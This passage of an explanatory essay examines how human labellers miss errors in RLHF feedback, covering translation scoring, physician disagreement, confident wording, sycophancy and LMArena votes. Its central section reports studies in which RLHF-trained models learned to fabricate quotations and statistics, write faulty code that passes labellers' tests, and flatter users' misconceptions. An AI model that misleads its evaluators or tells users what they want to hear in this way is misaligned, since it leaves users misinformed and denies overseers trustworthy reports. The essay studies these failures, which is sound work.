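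The weights don't measure how much harm an error could do. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave fairly stable rankings while still separating the systems. They also dropped the "critical" severity that many versions of MQM include, because what counts as critical often depends on how people will use the translation. The wrong dose therefore carries the same 5-point penalty as a wrong football score. A developer looking for dangerous errors would probably want to restore the critical level.

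General MQM guidelines recommend training annotators and suggest testing them on text with known errors. Freitag and colleagues kept their own instructions short because their professional translators had experience assessing translations, including with MQM. Their study therefore can't show how quickly a beginner could learn the scheme.

### Expertise or the marking scheme

In the original competition, raters scored translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, rated the translations from Chinese, while a mix of researchers and translators rated those from English. Freitag and colleagues collected three further sets of ratings. Crowdworkers and one group of professional translators each scored segments from 0 to 6, and another group of professional translators used MQM. The table gives the ranks for some of the translations, where 1 is best.

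| Translation | Original WMT | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German: human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German: human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German: OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese–English: human A | Not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English: human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English: VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
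| Chinese–English: THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Both professional groups ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The Chinese–English translation Human B changed rank the most, from last of nine in the original ratings to second of ten under MQM. Human P, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, also rose sharply. The researchers think crowdworkers prefer literal translations that are easier to rate.

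Most of the change in ranking seems to come from expertise. The crowdworkers and the first professional group used the same scale, but only the professionals ranked all the human translations highest. Switching the professionals from that scale to MQM hardly changed the order. The comparison is imperfect because three professionals rated each segment but only one crowdworker did, and averaging several ratings removes some random error.

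The professionals also gave lower and more varied scores. For English–German, their average scores for the ten translations ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowdworkers' ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. Like preference labels, these scores don't show whether the crowdworkers missed errors or were more lenient about them.

The choice of scheme may matter more for individual segments. Kendall's tau between the professionals' 0–6 scores and the MQM scores was only about 0.5 at that level. Leaving ties aside, this means that the two methods put three-quarters of pairs in the same order, compared with half if they were unrelated. Some of this disagreement would probably appear between any two groups of translators, but it still matters for RLHF because a reward model learns from labels on individual responses, not from a system's average rank.

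The detailed marks also show that accuracy errors were more often major than fluency errors were. In English–German translations, 24% of accuracy errors were major, compared with about 2% of fluency errors. In Chinese–English translations, the figures were 69% and about 11%. Labellers who looked mainly at spelling and style, as many of Clark's untrained participants did, would therefore miss many of the most serious mistakes.

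Professionals also differed in how strictly they marked. The strictest of the six Chinese–English translators gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, although they rated similar amounts of output from each system. The study treats the professionals' combined marks as the standard, so it can't measure what share of errors they missed.

### Crowdworkers who passed a test

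Freitag and colleagues did not ask crowdworkers to use MQM, so their study does not show whether marking errors helps people with less expertise. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method with crowdworkers but did not compare it with simple ratings. The workers read short texts, such as weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, that language models had written from data. They highlighted each problem and chose a category for it, such as "contradictory" if the text conflicted with the data or "not checkable" if the data was not enough to check the claim.

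To select workers, the researchers started with 230 native English speakers who had good records on the hiring platform, and gave them a tutorial with examples of each kind of error. The candidates then marked errors in five texts, and the researchers compared these marks with their own using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a candidate misses errors or marks things that aren't errors. Fifty candidates scored above 0.5 and passed, and 45 of them took part in the main task.

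The researchers later checked 108 of these workers' marks and judged only 49 to be correct.

| Researchers' verdict | Marks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partially correct | 4 |
| Real problem, wrong category | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

If the first three groups count as successes, about 65% of the marks pointed at least partly to a real problem. That may be enough if a second person reviews every mark. But 29% were false alarms, although workers had instructions to mark only errors they were sure about. The check also can't measure how many errors the workers missed, because it started from the passages they had highlighted.

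The qualification test had only five texts, so some candidates could have passed partly by luck. The right answers were also uncertain. The seven researchers who prepared the reference marks all worked on the same 12 texts, and their average agreement with one another was an F1 score of 0.44, below the pass mark for the crowdworkers. They took the five test texts from these 12, though they may have chosen clearer ones.

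Kasner and colleagues also asked six language models to mark the same kinds of text. They checked 108 of the models' marks and judged 52 correct, so the models were about as accurate as the screened workers on this small sample. The models were also much cheaper, at $3.60 per thousand texts for OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with about $500 for crowdworkers. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

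### Physicians and explicit criteria

A developer can also ask experts a narrower question. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on health conversations, physicians judged whether a response met a written criterion. This avoids the trade-offs in a preference comparison, because a clear layout can't make up for failing a criterion about medical content. But like InstructGPT's yes/no flags, each verdict covers only what its criterion describes.

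*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases even with explicit criteria. It analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Each case combined a conversation, a response and a criterion, and nearly all cases had verdicts from two physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. This is lower than the 77.5% of cases in which physicians did not split, probably because OpenAI's measure gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one. About 77% of all verdicts were "met", so two physicians who answered at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only about 0.36 by this rough calculation.

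Some splits between two physicians may reflect reasonable differences of opinion about what a good answer requires. If every case had one right answer, one physician in each split would be wrong, and at least about 11% of all verdicts would be wrong.

Training physicians to be equally strict would probably not help much, because differences in how lenient physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. They found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

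Missing information made a clearer difference to how often physicians disagreed. In a separate group process, physicians had already sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain. Giving physicians more complete conversations might therefore reduce disagreement more than further training would. But this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

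The criteria on emergency referrals come closest to testing for unsafe advice, such as telling someone with severe chest pain to wait until morning. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of these cases, slightly more than the overall rate. Some may have overlooked a dangerous omission, and others may have disagreed about when a patient needs emergency care.

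## Confident wording and missed factual errors

The wording of a response can also affect whether labellers notice its errors, because people tend to believe a speaker who sounds sure. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in two experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first measured how well overall scores reflect particular errors, then changed the tone of responses to see whether labellers would mark fewer errors in the confident ones.

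### How much each error lowered the score

The first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were the human-written originals from the same datasets. Crowdworkers from Prolific, a website for paid studies, read two texts at a time. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group answered ten yes/no questions about each text. These covered harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's limits, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request and self-contradiction.

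The researchers then predicted the first group's scores from the second group's answers:

score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here e₁ is 1 if labellers marked the first error in a text and 0 if they did not, w₁ is the number of points that this error takes off, and b is the expected score of a text without errors. The weights come from Lasso regression, which balances accurate prediction against a penalty on every weight, so errors that add little to the prediction get a weight of zero.

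Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals more than false statements.

The Lasso penalty doesn't explain this difference, because it reduced the weight of refusal more than that of factual errors, and refusal still had the highest weight. In the usual version of the method, with the setting Hosking and colleagues chose, the penalty lowers the weight of an error that occurs in a share p of texts by roughly 0.01 / (p(1 − p)) points. Labellers marked a refusal in about 2% of texts and a factual error in about 6%, so refusal lost about 0.5 points and factual errors about 0.2.

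Unreliable marks may partly explain why factual errors have such a small weight in predicting the overall score. When several labellers checked the same texts, their agreement was 0.94 on refusal but only 0.64 on factual errors. These figures use Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement but gives higher values than kappa when errors are rare. Two labellers who each marked a random 16% of texts would score about 0.63. If many of the marks were wrong, they would predict the overall score less well than the real errors would. We also can't tell from the small weight, or from a preference label, whether the people who gave the scores missed the errors or forgave them.

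The result is almost no evidence about unsafe content, because labellers marked only the equivalent of two or three texts out of 900 as harmful. At that rate the penalty is about 3.6 points, and the best and worst scores are only four points apart, so harmfulness was almost certain to get a weight of zero. Hosking and colleagues note that their prompts were unlikely to produce harmful responses, and they dropped the question about harmfulness from the second experiment.

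They also found that the order of the questions mattered. Labellers in the second group gave an overall score after marking errors, and in almost every category their scores matched the marked errors more closely than the first group's scores. OpenAI used the same order for InstructGPT, asking labellers to flag problems before ranking. This order may help labellers keep errors in mind, though the match is probably closer partly because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores.

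### What the distractor test showed

The researchers checked that labellers were paying attention by including some pairs in which one text answered a different prompt. A request for a gin recipe might appear with a guide to repairing a bicycle. Labellers scored the mismatched text below the other one more than 97% of the time.

In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing.

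Labellers can pass a distractor test without checking any facts, since they only have to notice that the text answers a different request. Hosking and colleagues' labellers also marked distractors as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not rise in the same way.

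Hosking and colleagues suspect that labellers quickly form an overall impression of a response, which then influences their answers about particular errors. Some labellers may instead have misunderstood the question and marked irrelevant answers as incorrect. If the first explanation is right, labellers could also miss errors in responses that make a good impression, just as they report errors that aren't there in responses that make a bad one.

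### Changing the tone

In the second experiment, the researchers gave models an extra instruction that labellers could not see. They told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language, or to use complex language. They also collected some responses with no extra instruction, for a total of 1,500. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the responses' quality, marked their errors and rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers marked errors in 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

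The table gives the share of responses with each error, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistent with request: crowd | Inconsistent with request: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

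The authors found more factual errors in the assertive responses than in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked fewer. The authors' error rate was higher than the crowdworkers' by about 5 percentage points for cautious responses and 22 for assertive ones. If the authors' rates are right, the crowdworkers missed at least 43% of the factual errors in cautious responses, 79% in ordinary ones and 91% in assertive ones, even if every error they marked was real.

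These miss rates are high for annotators who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A lack of time may be one reason. The researchers paid £0.60 per pair and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. That time had to cover reading two responses, answering seven questions about each and looking anything up.

The true error rates are uncertain. The authors' percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the increase could be chance. The authors' expectations could also have biased their counts, since they could recognise an assertive tone as they read. But crowdworkers marked over two-thirds fewer errors in the assertive responses than in the cautious ones. If they had caught the same share of errors in both, the assertive responses would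 have contained fewer than a third as many errors, whereas the authors found more.

A more serious problem is that the hidden instructions changed the responses' content as well as their style. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious response from one of Cohere's Command models included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and described ordinary gin instead. Labellers were therefore comparing different claims, some of which may have been easier to check.

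Some details do point to tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors at similar rates in simple and complex language (5.1% and 4.4%), so not every change of style had this effect. They also marked repetition in only 1.2% of assertive responses, while the authors marked it in 10.5%. Labellers can notice repetition without looking anything up, so this gap suggests that they read assertive text less critically in general. However, the authors' figure represents only about six responses.

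Assertive responses also got higher scores. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, so either rating would account for a little under half of the variation in the other. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether an assertive tone makes people rate a response more highly or whether better responses simply sound more assertive. If tone is the cause, labellers will like a response containing a fabrication more when it sounds confident, and they will also be less likely to notice the fabrication. Training on their labels could then make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

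All the models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones would make different errors at different rates, but readers may well be just as inclined to trust confident text.

### Long answers and agreeable answers

Two other studies from 2023 varied different features of a response. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers to 40 general questions, so they knew which answers were wrong. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer, versions with minor or major factual errors, and versions with spelling or grammar mistakes. It wrote each of these at about 100 words and again at about 50, and the researchers edited any answers that lacked the intended errors.

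The major errors were not subtle. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Even so, crowdworkers preferred long answers with several major errors to short correct ones. Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, which chess players use and which amount to the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale. Converting the ratings back gives the expected share of comparisons that a long answer with major errors would win, counting a tie as half a win:

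| Opponent | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer | 41% | 17% |
| Short correct answer | 58% | 31% |

The 377 crowdworkers had excellent records on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. The 20 experts were experts in English rather than in the subjects of the questions, and all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They judged only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain, but they penalised the errors much more heavily than the crowdworkers did.

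Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This barely helped the crowdworkers, who still did not seem to look for errors. On accuracy alone, their judgments gave short answers with several major errors an Elo rating of 955 and short correct answers a rating of 963, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied responses that agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. To make the agreeing response as persuasive as possible, they had a Claude model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared this response with one that corrected the user and explained why.

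The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The researchers had not chosen them for holding the misconceptions, so flattery is unlikely to explain why some preferred the uncorrected answer. They had no internet access, and some were probably persuaded by it. Labellers who can look claims up might do better.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored the agreeing response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The 45% may be somewhat inflated because the researchers defined the hardest misconceptions as those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

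This pattern is weaker in real preference labels. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They estimated how much each feature affected labellers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

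*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses across three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied. The largest differences often occurred when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Labellers' preference for agreement is therefore a problem in particular kinds of conversation, and much less so in preference data as a whole.

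### Newer tests of confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided the main weakness of Hosking and colleagues' second experiment by changing only a few words. They used explanations that GPT-4V had written for moral judgements about a picture and a short scenario. They planted an omission, contradiction or invented detail in some of the explanations, then randomly gave each one a hedged, neutral or confident tone with words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely". Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

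The odds that a reader reported an error were about 0.61 times as high when the tone was confident as when it was neutral. If 66% of readers would report an error written in a neutral tone, about 54% would report it in a confident one. The effect is smaller than the one in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence that wording caused it is much stronger.

It is less clear that confident wording made people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. The estimate covers both flawed and error-free explanations, so participants may have become more reluctant to report any error, which would also reduce false alarms. Confident wording did not noticeably change how much they agreed with the judgement or trusted the system, so a developer who only asked labellers how much they trusted a response would miss the effect.

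| Explanation | Share of participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| Omission | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Participants missed about a third of the invented details, even though they could see the picture and scenario. They would probably miss a larger share of invented citations, which they could only check elsewhere. Moral judgements also leave more room for disagreement than most factual questions, so these rates may not apply to preference labels.

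Labellers might look up a claim if its wording made them doubt it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants a hard geography question and the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied too heavily on strongly worded answers in all five languages tested. When the researchers had GPT-4o state its confidence on a separate set of exam questions, about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong.

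Rathi and colleagues point out that people rely even more on plain answers that contain no expression of confidence. This matters because models rarely sound emphatic when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) classed only 2.1% of models' wrong answers as assertive, but 75.3% contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7% compared with 11.1%), but a labeller who checked only the hedged answers would still skip three-quarters of the wrong ones. Hosking and colleagues' results for responses with no extra instruction may therefore be the most relevant to ordinary use, and crowdworkers already missed most of the errors in those responses.

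People who know a subject can catch factual errors even when the wording gives no warning. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations by hand and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Users twice chose the option with the most mistakes, but one expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it invented something. The sample is too small to estimate how often either happens.

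Labellers can also pass a false statement because the rest of the response is accurate. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four datasets in which people had labelled whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a source. By a strict rule, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately, then compared the human labels with both the result of that rule and the average of the sentence verdicts. In two datasets, the human labels followed the average more closely for all five models. In the other two, they did so for only three of the five.

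Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models flagged the same sentence or sentences. An annotator checked 78 of these sentences against the sources and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. Missing such errors doesn't depend on an assertive tone, and a single invented reference in an otherwise accurate answer could also get past labellers.

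## Wrong answers that become more convincing after training

Labellers' blind spots can change the kinds of mistake a model makes when it trains on their labels. Lang and colleagues showed mathematically that RLHF favours whatever looks best to the labellers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models with RLHF and measured how often labellers accepted wrong answers before and after training.

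### Two tasks with known answers

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer to each question.

The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. The problems have an average of 34 tests each, which run a program on different inputs and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

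The researchers used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters. They trained both on example answers before RLHF began. For reading, they tried two reward models. They trained a task-specific one on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about similar questions, and a general one on preference data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and compare two models' responses.

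The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate the labellers. In a pilot study, labellers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with labellers' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two labellers (0.63).

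To judge the results, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python well. They had started with 45 and 20 people, respectively, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

Labellers had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They rated their confidence that the answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only 75% and 100% counted as approval.

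### More approval without more correct answers

After RLHF, labellers approved more answers in all three experiments, but the models were hardly more accurate. With the general reward model, accuracy on the reading questions fell by 1.8 percentage points.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Labellers' error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
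| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call the miss rate the false-positive rate, because accepting an answer as correct counts as a "positive" verdict in their study.

The researchers calculated the miss rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, about 100 in each comparison, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Greater leniency alone can't explain it either. With the general reward model, about half of the reading answers were wrong. If labellers had become more willing to approve right and wrong answers by the same amount, their overall error rate would have stayed about the same, but it rose by 7.4 points.

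Error rates rose for most labellers, so a few gullible ones don't explain the result either. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, though the programming result comes from only ten people and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Labellers also tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after, and their average time on a program rose from 540 to 558 seconds.

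### How training selects errors that labellers miss

During RLHF, wrong answers with obvious flaws become rarer because they score badly, but training doesn't penalize wrong answers whose flaws the reward model fails to detect, since these score as well as right ones. If the reward model and the labellers tend to miss similar flaws, the errors that remain will increasingly be ones that labellers miss.

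Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, both before and after training. Labellers catch 75% of the wrong answers whose argument contradicts itself, but only 25% of the rest, which rely on an invented quotation. In this simplified example, labellers never reject a right answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers with a contradictory argument | 24 | 8 |
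| Wrong answers with an invented quotation | 16 | 32 |
| Wrong answers caught | 18 + 4 = 22 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Wrong answers missed | 18 | 26 |
| Miss rate | 45% | 65% |
| Answers approved | 78 | 86 |

The labellers spot each kind of error as well as they did before, but the model now makes more of the kind they tend to miss. A developer relying on their verdicts would see errors fall from 22 to 14 and conclude that the model had improved by over a third.

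The answers that Wen and colleagues examined fit this explanation. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which labellers noticed easily. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. The model fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and labellers found the later ones more convincing.

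One question was what would happen if money went towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more funds. Before RLHF, the model gave a general argument about publishers' costs and income. After RLHF, it presented invented statistics as quotations from the passage, including large sums that open access would supposedly add to national economies. Even if these figures were real, they would not show that publishers gain anything. But a labeller who saw them wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

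In programming, labellers often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less code of this kind. Its faulty programs could also pass all of the three to five tests a labeller wrote, whereas faulty programs from the model before RLHF typically failed the first. One program passed all four of a labeller's tests and received a confidence rating of 100%, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so labellers had to rely more on their tests.

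Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with an accurate reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and the miss rate rose much less than in the first training. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

They also looked for signs of faulty programs in the trained model's internal activity. An earlier study had used a similar method to detect sabotaged programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Here the method did little better than guessing.

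### The missing passages

Wen and colleagues say their results arose from a standard RLHF process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They agree that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but after inspecting the code, they argue that faults in the experiment probably exaggerated the effect.

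The most serious fault is in the reading task. During RLHF, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set as insufficient. GPT-4o makes mistakes, but it answered 95% of the same questions correctly when it had the full text. The model being trained therefore had to guess in most cases.

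The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. If a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the model can raise its score only by sounding better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

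They then made the setup more realistic by switching to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, having it reason before choosing an answer, and rewriting the reward model's prompt. They ran this version once with the full passages and once with the shortened ones, using the general reward model both times.

| Setup | Passage during RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original, rerun | Shortened, and hidden from the reward model | Slightly lower than before |
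| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Shortened, and hidden from the reward model | Close to guessing |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full, for both models | 72%, up from 49% |

With the full passages, the model learned to answer correctly, which undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would have left accuracy unchanged on this task. Chandna and colleagues also report that the shortened passages no longer led to reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. But if reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, the model's wrong answers may still be getting more convincing.

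Only a new test with labellers could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. Even if the miss rate had risen as much as in the original study, the gain in accuracy could have outweighed it. If labellers had missed 46.7% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% after, they would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before RLHF, when accuracy was 49%, and about 20 after, when it was 72%.

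### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues published one version of their critique with a reply from the original authors, who say they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article against every answer. They did not tell the model to deceive anyone or explicitly reward deception, and they consider the effect on labellers unintended even though they knew the reward was flawed. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may still do the same.

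Comparing the reward model to hurried labellers is reasonable, because a labeller who never opens the source also rewards whatever sounds well supported. But the comparison doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should see less than a tenth of the passage. A developer who noticed this would want to fix it, and the original paper mentions neither the shortened passages nor the reward model's missing text. Without the passage, the task-specific reward model is also less realistic than it sounds. It learned from verdicts in an earlier study of AI debates, where software marked which quotations really appeared in the story, but Wen and colleagues' setup had no such check.

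One reader commenting on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that the study belongs with experiments that use unnatural training to produce a misbehaving model. That seems right for the reading task. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary products.

The programming result holds up better. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense code that labellers found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they did not test a corrected version.

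The reward for programs was still very weak because it checked only two easy tests. A developer with 34 tests would normally use all of them, as Wen and colleagues did when they trained with an accurate reward. The result is more relevant to work without a complete set of tests, such as long factual answers, where the developer may have little evidence beyond what labellers notice.

### More time, better tools and stronger models

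The time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't by itself explain the increase in misses. It may have made the increase larger, though. An ordinary reader takes about 15 minutes to read a passage of 3,700 words, but labellers had three minutes for the passage, the question and the argument. With more time, they might have caught many of the invented quotations, and a reward model trained on their verdicts could have learned to penalise such quotations. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare labellers of different ability, so they can't say how much of the increase would remain with more time or more able labellers.

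Tools might help more cheaply. Software can check almost instantly whether a quotation appears in a passage, and AI critics could point out other errors. But a quotation checker would not catch every misleading answer in the study. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with selected fragments of the real text, and a labeller said it had provided "the evidence needed". Retraining the model with a quotation checker would probably reduce invented quotations, but it could also make misleading uses of real ones more common.

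It is also unclear how far the results apply to today's much larger models. A stronger model gets more questions right, so bluffing would help it less often, and the gain from 49% to 72% in the corrected experiment shows how much having the necessary information can help. But on questions that are still too hard for it, a convincing wrong answer may be the easiest way to earn a high score. It may also write better arguments for wrong answers, and labellers will probably need more time or expertise to check them.

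Neither task involved unsafe content, but the same selection could happen with it. If labellers reliably rejected openly violent text but missed dangerous medical advice, training would remove the violence and leave the advice.

A miss rate measured before training may be too low afterwards. In the invented example, labellers missed 45% of errors before training and caught 14 errors afterwards. A developer who applied the old miss rate would estimate that there were about 25 errors in total (14 / 0.55), but there were 40. To get the right figure, the developer would have to measure the miss rate again on new responses from the trained model.

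## Votes by untrained users: LMArena and GPT-4o

Most of the labellers described so far worked from instructions, and many had passed a test first. Developers also learn from ordinary users, who judge responses while using a chatbot for their own purposes. These users have no training in what to look for, and some want things a developer would count as red flags. One source of their judgements is LMArena, a public website whose votes Wen and colleagues used to train their general reward model. Another is the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT, which contributed to an update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025.

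### How LMArena collects votes

A visitor to LMArena types any prompt and gets responses from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can vote for the better one or keep chatting first, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), published about a week after the site opened under that name, reported 4,700 valid votes. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* later reported more than 3 million votes, covering over 400 public models.

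Voters get very little guidance. Arena's *How It Works*, written after LMArena shortened its name to Arena, asks them to "decide which answer best fits your needs". Anyone may take part, and Arena's *FAQ* presents this as a strength because the company wants its evaluations to reflect people's lived experience and "not just expert opinion".

LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking, scoring each model rather than each response. It also lets voters record a tie or reject both responses as below standard. The second option resembles the "Both Fail" verdict that Sencar and colleagues gave their assessors. But Bradley–Terry scores only measure models against one another, so a vote against both responses can't lower both models' scores together. Finding out how often both models fail would require counting those votes separately.

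These votes can affect how models behave as well as how they rank. LMArena shares some of the feedback with developers and lets them test unreleased models under codenames. It also publishes datasets of votes, which anyone can use to train a reward model.

### Finding what the votes reward

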